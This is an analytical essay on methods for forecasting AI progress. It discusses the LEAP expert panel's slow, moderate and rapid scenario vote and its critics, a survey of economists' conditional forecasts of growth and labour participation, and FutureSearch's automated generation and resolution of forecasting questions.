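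There is some evidence that a detailed scenario can get the broad course of events right. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote one covering the years to 2026. Scott Alexander, his co-author on the later scenario AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 scenario could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". But Alexander is not a neutral judge, and people are more likely to remember a scenario that came roughly true than the many that did not.

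A single scenario also provides only its own milestones. If clearances never come, the AI 2027 series will show that the world has left the scenario's route but not which route it has taken. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, which could supply the missing milestones. A question writer with two rival scenarios could then ask forecasters how likely each milestone is under each scenario. A series of 16 questions would require 32 estimates from each forecaster, and these would replace the invented probabilities in the table above.

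## Three progress scenarios judged by a panel vote

Comparing rival scenarios milestone by milestone takes dozens of estimates from each forecaster. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a much shorter question. It described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked forecasters to predict how an expert panel will vote that December on which one fits best.

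The voters will come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part. The surveys are roughly monthly and have five or six questions each. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and earns about $167, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy and good written explanations. The institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel had finished its ninth survey by June 2026 and that recent surveys had covered robotics, security and AI research.

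### What the experts will vote on

The scenarios run to about two pages. These are some of the things AI can do in each:

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature well, but breakthroughs remain almost entirely human | Helps teams make rapid advances, but not revolutionary ones | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person about 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
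| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
| Home robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

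The panel votes on what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if using it costs no more than paying a 2025 professional for the same amount of time, and if the AI is about as reliable as that professional.

Forecasters had to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. For example, a forecaster might answer 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. The three numbers had to add up to 100%, so each forecaster made only two independent estimates.

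### Why ask about a vote

No statistical agency will announce whether AI progress was "rapid", and well-informed people could disagree about it even in 2030. The institute can still reward accurate forecasts by having a panel vote and treating each scenario's share of the vote as the result. Settling a question by what judges say, rather than by an outside fact, is called intersubjective resolution. The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so someone who predicts 20% for a scenario that gets 50% of the vote loses 30² = 900 points.

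Murphy and colleagues use "intersubjective" more narrowly, for methods that score people by comparing their answers with those of other participants. None of the first three surveys used these methods, but the question's text proposes one for the 2030 vote, to encourage honest answers. Without it, panellists might be tempted to vote for whatever they had predicted, though the temptation should be small because one vote among 339 moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points.

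Who will vote is less clear. According to the question, the panel was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% industry staff and 10% economists, and a new panel with that mix would be formed if the balance changed significantly. By the end of the third survey, computer scientists made up only 22% and economists had doubled to 20%. The shift may matter little, because the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts on most questions.

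### A share of the vote is not a probability

On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The original report, published in November 2025, described the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, which is different from the predicted share of the panel's votes.

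Suppose one forecaster is certain that exactly half the panel will vote for rapid. Another expects everyone to vote for it or nobody to, and thinks the two results equally likely. If r is the share a forecaster reports, m is the average share they expect and v is the variance (a measure of how uncertain they are), their expected penalty is

(r − m)² + v

Whatever v is, the best report is r = m. Both forecasters should therefore answer 50%, even though they disagree completely about what will happen:

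| What the forecaster expects | Best answer | Chance that a majority votes for rapid |
|---|---|---|
| An even split, for certain | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone or nobody, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| A 51% share, for certain | 51% | 100% |

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the mistake to confusing a candidate's predicted vote share with their chance of winning. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

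Bouchard's other analogy works less well. In it, forecasters predict what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The result will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. Under a squared penalty, that answer would lose 4,900 points on average, while 51% would lose about 2,500. The best answer is the probability of an eruption, because the volcanologists are certain to agree and to be right. A panel voting on three long descriptions of AI is much more like an electorate.

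The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how large the difference could be. In a slightly simplified version of titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 86% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% of the panel to vote for rapid anyway. Their best answer is

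0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results, even though the forecaster's belief about AI is the same under either penalty.

The calculation also works in reverse. If someone with the same view of the panel had answered 23%, the average in the survey, they would be giving rapid progress a probability of only

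(23 − 20) / (86 − 20) ≈ 5%

Probably few respondents reasoned this way. Titotal noted that the question filled three and a half pages, mostly scenario text, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to answer. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The answers behind the 23% are therefore probably a mix of vote shares and probabilities, which nobody can now separate.

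By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording does not correct the answers of people who misunderstood the question.

### What the authors said in defence

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, told titotal that asking forecasters to predict the panel's vote separates their own stubbornness from the evidence. A forecaster might insist that progress is rapid whatever happens. His opinion would be uninformative, but his prediction of how his colleagues will vote could still be useful, and the institute could reward him if that prediction was accurate.

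Titotal replied that one number cannot do this. If Bob predicts a 50% share, he may think rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will recognise it, or he may think the panel's members vote at random. Titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that each will get the most votes, and then for the share of the panel that will recognise each scenario if it happens. The first question would show what people believe, and the institute could score the answers to the other two.

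This is better, but it raises the number of independent estimates from two to seven. A less demanding fix would be to ask for a range, as LEAP already does for other questions. The forecaster who is sure of an even split would put both the 25th and 75th percentiles of the rapid share at 50%, while the one who expects everyone or nobody to choose rapid would put them at 0% and 100%. The direct question about probabilities would add only two estimates, and it would be worth asking even if it were never scored. The first survey already included a question like that, which asked for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 will match that of various past technologies. The institute told respondents that it would never resolve the question, and offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations.

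Karger also objected that the mistake had no large effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted this, and the criticism concerned only one of the 18 questions. But few of the others were about AI progress as a whole, and people tend to quote numbers like "a 23% chance of rapid progress" without reading the rest of the report.

### The lowest option was already high

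Bouchard had first complained that respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose, because even the slow one has robots that load dishwashers. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, put the arrival of a reliable household robot in mid-2032, although that question has stricter conditions. Bouchard worried that calling such a future "slow" would lead people to treat it as the least that could happen and raise their expectations for everything else.

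One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers this case, since someone who expects stagnation can choose the slow scenario as the closest fit. The author's main defence was that more scenarios would describe more futures but lengthen the survey, and tired respondents give worse answers. LEAP's other questions cover the possibilities that this one leaves out.

The defence is reasonable for the vote itself, but it means a vote for "slow" could come from someone who sees steady improvement or from someone who sees none. A fourth option, "less progress than any of these", would have added one estimate and one line of text. Bouchard's worry about inflated expectations is harder to assess, because the institute published answers to only one version of the question. Wording can matter, though. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the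 risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The author considered this a problem with measuring very small probabilities rather than with phrasing, and said that LEAP was running its own tests of wording.

Respondents interpreted the slow scenario very differently. Bouchard thought it described something close to general AI, while some panellists told the institute that AI had already reached the scenario in 2025. The 2030 vote could therefore be split even if everyone agrees on what AI can do by then.

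### One vote for five kinds of progress

Each scenario moves every area forward together, which is the larger problem for anyone interested in routes. The five areas in the table, with three levels each, can combine in 3⁵ = 243 ways, but the vote offers only three. Respondents are told that progress may be uneven and that they should choose the best overall match, but they are given no rule for weighing one area against another.

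Suppose that by 2030 AI does years of research in weeks and writes better software than any person, but robots still struggle with dishwashers and no car can drive itself everywhere. One panellist might vote for the rapid scenario because they think research matters most, while another might vote for the moderate scenario as a rough average. They would agree on every fact, and a forecaster who had predicted all those facts correctly would still have to guess how the panel would weigh them.

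The same vote can also come from very different futures. A majority for the moderate scenario might mean that AI had advanced at a medium pace everywhere, or that it had transformed research while hardly affecting the physical world. The second future is much closer to the route in AI 2027, where AI speeds up AI research first. In that future, the sceptics from the institute's earlier collaboration could still be right that robots lag behind software. A government would prepare for these two futures differently.

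The scenarios also leave out who builds the AI, so forecasters A and B, who disagree about that, could make identical predictions about each option's share. The question measures pace, and it is informative about the route only if one route is faster than another.

Voting on each area separately would fix part of this. With five areas, forecasters would give ten independent estimates instead of two, and the results would show which areas had moved ahead of the others. If the institute repeated the vote every year, it could also ask which area the panel will call rapid first. That would turn the scenarios into a sequence of milestones with little extra work for respondents, who have to read about all five areas anyway.

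### Mathematics leaves the slow scenario behind

In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new, workable solutions to difficult problems, so scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. Mathematics stopped fitting this description in 2026. By August, the forecaster de Neufville had written in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models could solve important open problems in mathematics. A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that they were much good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge.

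LEAP had asked more precisely whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which had been solved by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records that 277 experts took part in the survey. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. The survey closed in September 2025. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that fourteen months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI.

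A panellist voting today could still choose the slow scenario. Its text is about science in general, and laboratory experiments need equipment and time that proofs do not. A result that took thousands of AI agents might also cost more than the rules allow. Above all, the panellist might give more weight to robots and driving. But no panellist could justify the vote by saying that the scenario's description of research is accurate for mathematics. Someone who expected all progress to stop now would find that none of the three scenarios fit, because AI would be past the slow scenario in mathematics and perhaps short of it in household chores.

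Other LEAP forecasts became outdated even faster. In its fourth survey, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The underestimate was still large, and it fits a wider pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less.

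A question writer can't avoid this by setting higher thresholds, because nobody knows in advance which areas will move fastest. An area-by-area vote would at least limit the problem, since the robot options could stay useful even if the research options became outdated. A question can also compare AI with something that doesn't change. The question about AI's impact by 2040 uses a scale from the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Electricity will be as good a comparison in 2030 as it was in 2025, so LEAP could repeat the question word for word.

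### What will enable or block general AI

LEAP did so in its eighth survey, which ran in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups had come to expect a larger impact, but these averages don't show how AI will produce it.

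The survey also used a panel vote better than the first survey did. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that general AI exists. To count, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Because the question sets a majority as the threshold, a forecast of 80% is a probability. But it is the probability that the panel will agree, so someone may give a low answer because they expect experts to be slow to do so.

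The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would ever agree. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% overall chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The survey question most useful for learning about routes was about which factors will enable or block general AI by 2040. The institute's June summary reports the dates but not the answers to this question. The omission is unfortunate because the obstacles people expect determine how they should react to news. If a treaty on AI collapsed, someone who had expected governments to restrict the largest training runs should consider general AI by 2040 much more likely, while someone who doubted that developers would find a way for AI to keep learning after training should hardly change their forecast.

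The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth survey around one mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, and asked about data centres, hiring and the value of AI companies. Experts and superforecasters gave similar numbers on most questions but disagreed deeply in their written explanations. Some thought high valuations and rapid construction were signs of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

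Written explanations are slow to read and hard to compare, so a list of factors is a good compromise. To build a list of barriers to using AI, LEAP first asked panellists to name them in their own words. Murphy and colleagues then turned the common answers into eight barriers, including unreliability, regulation and cost. In the next survey, they asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each barrier had significantly slowed the use of AI. Because the experts supply the options, the question writer is less likely to leave out an important one.

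A list of factors for general AI could work in the same way, with a vote in 2040. Experts would vote on what had enabled general AI if it existed by then, or on what had blocked it if it did not. Exactly one of these votes would take place, so forecasters would be scored on half of their answers. Based on the median expert's numbers, there is roughly an 80% chance that this would be the half about obstacles. As with cause questions, attribution would be a problem. For example, if export controls led to a shortage of chips, experts could name either one as the obstacle.

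Forecasters A and B would give different answers only on the half about what had enabled it, which they would each expect to count 40% of the time. Even then, they could agree on entries on the list like more computing power and better algorithms, which would help a state project and a private company alike. They would disagree about "a government-run project" and "private investment", but a list made mostly by technical experts might include neither.

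## Economic forecasts made under each AI scenario

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios leave out AI's effects on jobs and incomes, and economists disagree widely about those. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). A forecast near the bottom of that range could come from someone who expects AI to stall, or from someone who expects very capable AI that companies are slow to adopt. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these views by asking for economic forecasts under each scenario.

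### Three layers of questions

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its five groups were 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. They answered three layers of questions about the United States:

- What will growth, work, inequality and other measures look like in 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account?
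- How likely is each AI scenario, and what will the same measures be if it happens?
- How would each of six policies, such as retraining or a universal basic income, change growth and participation in work, both overall and if AI progress is rapid?

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, so they put 61.4% on moderate or rapid progress. Yet their median forecast of annual GDP growth was 2.5% for both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, close to the rate of about 2.4% over the past five years. Their most common reason for expecting so little change was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

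The forecasts for 2050 change more if respondents assume rapid progress. The table gives each group's medians, with the company and policy groups combined as "AI experts". Labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
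| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The US has had similar rates of economic growth and labor force participation before. The economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and participation was below 60% before large numbers of women took paid work.

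The economists' forecasts depend partly on how the researchers weighted the responses. Those who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists. Without the weights, the forecasts under rapid progress would be 58% for participation instead of 55%, and 4.0% for growth instead of 3.5%.

The medians also combine two different views of rapid progress. About 23% of the economists (weighted) expected rapid progress to bring growth of at least 5% a year by 2030. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 under that scenario was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the rest. The first group expected AI to replace a large share of workers, while the rest expected something closer to an ordinary technology boom.

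Respondents to the policy questions had to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy, so the questions were directly about the policy's effect, unlike the conditional pairs in the 2023 workshop. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. The question about support did not specify a scenario, so an economist who would want a job guarantee only if AI progress were rapid might give the same answer as one who would never want it.

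### Two reasons to disagree about growth

Suppose two economists, Ana and Ben, forecast annual growth of 3.6% and 2.4%. They might disagree about the pace of AI. Both expect growth of 6% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not, but Ana gives rapid progress a 40% chance and Ben gives it 10%:

Ana: 0.40 × 6% + 0.60 × 2% = 3.6%

Ben: 0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.4%

Or they might disagree about its effects. Both give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but Ana thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 8.4% and Ben thinks 3.6%:

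Ana: 0.25 × 8.4% + 0.75 × 2% = 3.6%

Ben: 0.25 × 3.6% + 0.75 × 2% = 2.4%

A question about GDP alone would get the answers 3.6% and 2.4% in both cases. But Ana and Ben's GDP forecasts under rapid AI progress are identical in the first case and 4.8 points apart in the second. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) describes a similar puzzle on Metaculus, where forecasters expected rapid AI progress but fairly flat economic trends. They might expect AI to have small economic effects, or the flat trends might hide uncertainty and disagreement about large ones.

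Karger and his co-authors measured the two kinds of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine picking an economist at random, then picking a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and finally picking a growth rate from the economist's forecast for that scenario. If we did this many times, the growth rates would vary, and the law of total variance splits that variation in two:

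Total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' average growth rates

The variation within scenarios and the variation between them each have two sources. Within a scenario, growth rates vary because each economist is unsure how fast the economy will grow and because economists expect different growth rates. Between scenarios, they vary because each economist is unsure which scenario will occur and because economists give the scenarios different probabilities.

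With p for an economist's probability of rapid progress, and g for the gap between average growth with rapid progress and without it, the part due to disagreement about pace is

g² × Var(p)

The part due to disagreement about effects is the variance of the economists' expected growth in each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability.

In the first case, g is 4 points, and Ana's and Ben's probabilities are each 0.15 from their average, so disagreement about pace contributes 4² × 0.15² = 0.36. In the second, their forecasts for rapid progress are each 2.4 points from their average, and the scenario has a 25% chance, so disagreement about effects contributes 0.25 × 2.4² = 1.44. If each economist's forecast within a scenario has a standard deviation of 1 point, the full split is:

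| Source of variance | Ana and Ben disagree about pace | Ana and Ben disagree about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement about growth in a scenario | 0 | 1.44 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 2.64 | 3.00 |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 0.36 | 0 |
| Total | 4.00 | 5.44 |

### What the economists disagreed about

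The researchers asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles overall and under rapid progress. They fitted a distribution to each set, then worked out what each economist must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. These are the results for the economists:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome in a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
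| Disagreement about the outcome in a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement among the economists. Karger and colleagues conclude that the economists disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast it would arrive. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the economic effects accounts for more than 50 times as much variance as disagreement about the speed of arrival.

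That ratio exaggerates the difference. Ana's and Ben's overall forecasts were equally far apart in both cases, but the method gave 1.44 for disagreement about effects and 0.36 for disagreement about pace. The method squares the disagreement about effects before weighting it by the scenario's probability, so the imbalance grows as the scenario becomes less likely. It is fourfold at a probability of 25% and about sevenfold at the economists' 14%.

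A simpler comparison uses the quartiles, the forecasts that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the economists. For growth by 2030:

- The quartiles for the chance of rapid progress were 6.7% and 20%. Growth is about 1 point higher with rapid progress than without it, so this difference changes an overall growth forecast by 0.13 points.
- The quartiles for growth under rapid progress were 2.9% and 4.5%. Weighted by the 14% chance of rapid progress, that difference changes an overall forecast by 0.22 points.
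- The quartiles for growth were 0.7 points apart in the slow scenario and 0.8 in the moderate one. Weighted by the chances of those scenarios, these differences change an overall forecast by about 0.65 points.

Disagreement about the effects of rapid progress still matters more than disagreement about its pace, but less than twice as much. Most of the disagreement about growth concerns futures without rapid progress, where economists could be disagreeing about ageing or trade as much as about AI. So the study gives good evidence that economists' disagreement isn't mainly about pace, but weaker evidence that it is mainly about highly capable AI.

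Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about pace. The economists differed widely on the probability of the slow scenario, with quartiles of 16.8% and 60%. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress will forecast different growth for the combined scenario, and the method counts it as disagreement about effects. This difference probably accounts for a small part of the result, since median growth was only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one.

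### The case that the disagreement is about AI

Karger and colleagues present their result as a reply to the economist Tom Cunningham, whose conclusion they quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham bases this view on published forecasts rather than a survey. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them with their main assumptions. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07% a year to productivity growth, assuming that companies use it profitably for 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. At the high end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years, and a model from Epoch AI gives 30%.

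Cunningham points out that Acemoglu's forecast effectively assumes that AI will not improve. Korinek and Suh's forecast assumes that AI will improve until it can replace people completely. Most of the gap between such forecasts probably comes from their assumptions about AI.

Both conclusions could be right, because they concern different disagreements. Cunningham compares models with very different assumptions about AI, while the survey compares economists who mostly thought rapid progress unlikely and expected it to have moderate effects. Some people in the AI industry expect far more progress than the rapid scenario describes, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may not represent these views. They also capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. With the cap, someone who expects growth of 2%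 without rapid progress and 30% with it has a gap of 8 points instead of 28, which greatly reduces the importance of pace. But the cap also reduces disagreement about effects, so removing it might not change the conclusion.

A second survey offers some support for the study. In February 2026, the institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, a shorter version of the questions. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as much as in the main study, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was again 2.5%. Because forecast growth differs by only 1 point between the scenarios, an extra 10 percentage points of probability should add 0.1 points to growth. Economists who expected much larger effects would have had to raise their growth forecasts noticeably.

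### Whether the forecasts add up

An overall forecast should agree with the scenario forecasts and the scenario probabilities behind it. For the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, weighting the medians gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

which matches their overall forecast. The same calculation for participation in 2030 gives 60.8%, against a stated 61.0%. The AI experts' growth forecasts for 2050 fit less well. Their median probabilities, rescaled to total 100%, imply growth of about 3.8%, but their overall median was 3.0%.

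This mismatch could arise even if every forecaster was consistent. The weighted sum must equal the overall forecast only if the forecasts are means, and the survey asked for medians. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 14% chance that AI causes 20% growth and an 86% chance that growth is 2%. The mean is about 4.5%, but the median is 2%, because that outcome has more than half the probability. A low overall median can therefore hide a large expected effect, which is another reason to ask for scenario forecasts separately.

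The overall median must lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians, which gives one valid check on median forecasts. The researchers asked experts and superforecasters to revisit answers that failed this check, but did not contact the public. They left out any answers that still failed. The main comparison of growth forecasts then included 64 of the 69 economists, but only 261 of the 401 members of the public.

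Another check compared the weighted sum of the scenario forecasts with the overall forecast. The published rule, which may contain a misprint, flagged a difference only if it was more than five times the overall forecast. Someone with an overall growth forecast of 2.5% would have passed unless the weighted sum was above 15% or below −10%.

The ranges must also be consistent with each other. The variance of an economist's overall forecast cannot be smaller than the variance of their forecast under rapid progress multiplied by the chance they give rapid progress. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and their growth forecast has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points under rapid progress and 1 point overall. Rapid progress alone then contributes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the overall variance, which is more than the total of 1.

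Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions failed this test, and the researchers removed them from the decomposition. Some failures may come from the fitted curves rather than the economists' beliefs. But people who think rapid progress is likely and its effects very uncertain fail the test most easily, so removing their distributions could understate both kinds of disagreement.

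### Dates and wording

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first set of outcomes covers growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030. An AI system that appears in mid-2030 could put the world in the rapid scenario without having affected that growth. This mismatch reduces the difference between the scenarios' growth forecasts and makes the pace of AI progress appear less important.

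The 2050 forecasts have the reverse problem. Two economists might agree that AI progress will be moderate until 2030, but one expects AI to overtake people in every job by 2040 and the other expects progress to stall. Their forecasts for 2050 should differ widely, and in the decomposition this would count as a disagreement about economic effects even though it is entirely about AI. This may explain part of the 39.7% for participation in 2050. A better design would ask about growth from 2031 to 2035 under each scenario, and include a separate description of AI in 2050 for the later forecasts.

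The wording of the scenarios can also make forecasters appear to disagree about economics when they don't. Each scenario covers several areas at once, so Ana might imagine rapid progress with capable robots and Ben might imagine it without them. Even if they agreed that growth would be 8.4% with the robots and 3.6% without, the decomposition would give 1.44 for disagreement about effects.

Karger and colleagues accept that this could account for some of their result, but think the effect was limited. Respondents who departed from the written scenario usually did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. That consistency is reassuring, but two people who both assume slower progress in robotics can still have very different robots in mind. Asking for growth forecasts with and without capable robots would directly test how much those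 differences matter.

Thinking Aides' *Groupthink* praises separating overall forecasts from scenario forecasts but finds the scenarios too optimistic about AI. A forecaster who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes may still choose that scenario. If they then forecast low growth, they will seem to disagree about AI's effects with forecasters who take the scenario literally. The researchers displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, which may have pulled forecasts for all three scenarios toward past growth rates.

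### Resolving and paying for the forecasts

The economic outcomes are easy to resolve, since US government agencies publish growth and participation figures. The scenarios are harder to resolve because, as in LEAP, they depend on an expert panel's verdict. Unlike LEAP, this study treats the answers as probabilities rather than shares of a vote. If the panel were split between moderate and rapid progress, a scorer wouldn't know which conditional forecast to score, even with a precise growth figure. Even with a clear verdict, the scorer would have to annul the forecasts for the other two scenarios.

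The researchers paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour and the superforecasters $60 an hour for five to ten hours of work. They offered prizes for insightful explanations but did not pay anyone for accuracy. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and 121 met the criteria for the final sample.

The survey took eight hours on average. Growth alone required 16 numbers. For each of the two dates, each economist gave three percentiles overall, three under rapid progress, and one median for each of the other scenarios. The first two layers came to about 160 numbers across 15 economic measures, and the policy effects added roughly 50 more. Most of these were not needed to find out what the economists disagreed about. The decomposition of growth at one date used only seven numbers from each economist: the chance of rapid progress and the two sets of percentiles.

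## Using AI models to write and answer the questions

The economists' survey took each respondent about eight hours, and McCaslin and colleagues thought their interview method was too expensive for most subjects. AI models can now draft questions, forecast the answers and search the web for the outcomes, which makes some of this work almost free.

### From a news article to a resolved question

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that wrote 1,499 questions in six days in autumn 2025. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. The system works in six steps:

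1. It starts from 2,500 source texts: 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of company revenue forecasts. Without a source text, models tend to repeat themselves or choose topics too broad to resolve.
2. An AI agent with web search drafts one to seven rough questions from each text, 14,073 in all. In earlier trials without web search, models asked about things that were already settled, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 after its operator had moved it to 2026.
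3. Another agent adds dates and resolution criteria.
4. Three more agents grade each question for quality, clarity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three survive. A fourth agent makes a quick forecast to catch questions with obvious answers, though there were so few that the researchers kept them.
5. The system removes duplicates, which leaves about one draft in nine.
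6. After the deadline, three agents look up each answer. If they disagree, an agent running on another company's model gives its own answer.

The researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous. An expert checked 100 of them by hand and found three that nobody could resolve, because the specified sources had not published the data. If every failure rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, the estimated failure rate is (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so the system probably does better, but its questions all closed within three months, which left less time for problems to arise. Other forecasters rated a sample of 149 more harshly, judging 8% to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% to be trivial or uninteresting.

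The automated resolver made four mistakes on the 100 questions. The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

The agents had the most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. One question asked whether the US would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents searched the web, found no report and answered no, but the answer was in a database they had not searched properly. A question about whether a government had quietly taken control of an AI company through contracts would be difficult for the same reason.

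Bosse and colleagues left conditional questions to future work, but their question set includes at least one, about whether three states would pay to keep national parks open if the federal government shut down.

### Splitting a question into parts

The same team tested whether splitting a question into subquestions improves the forecast. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, and a model researched and forecast each one. A second model then used the results to answer the original question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without subquestions to 0.132 with them; always answering 50% would score 0.25. The improvement appeared in 94% of random resamples of the questions, so it is probably real. But the forecasts that used subquestions also drew on more research, some of it done two days later, and either advantage could explain a gain this small.

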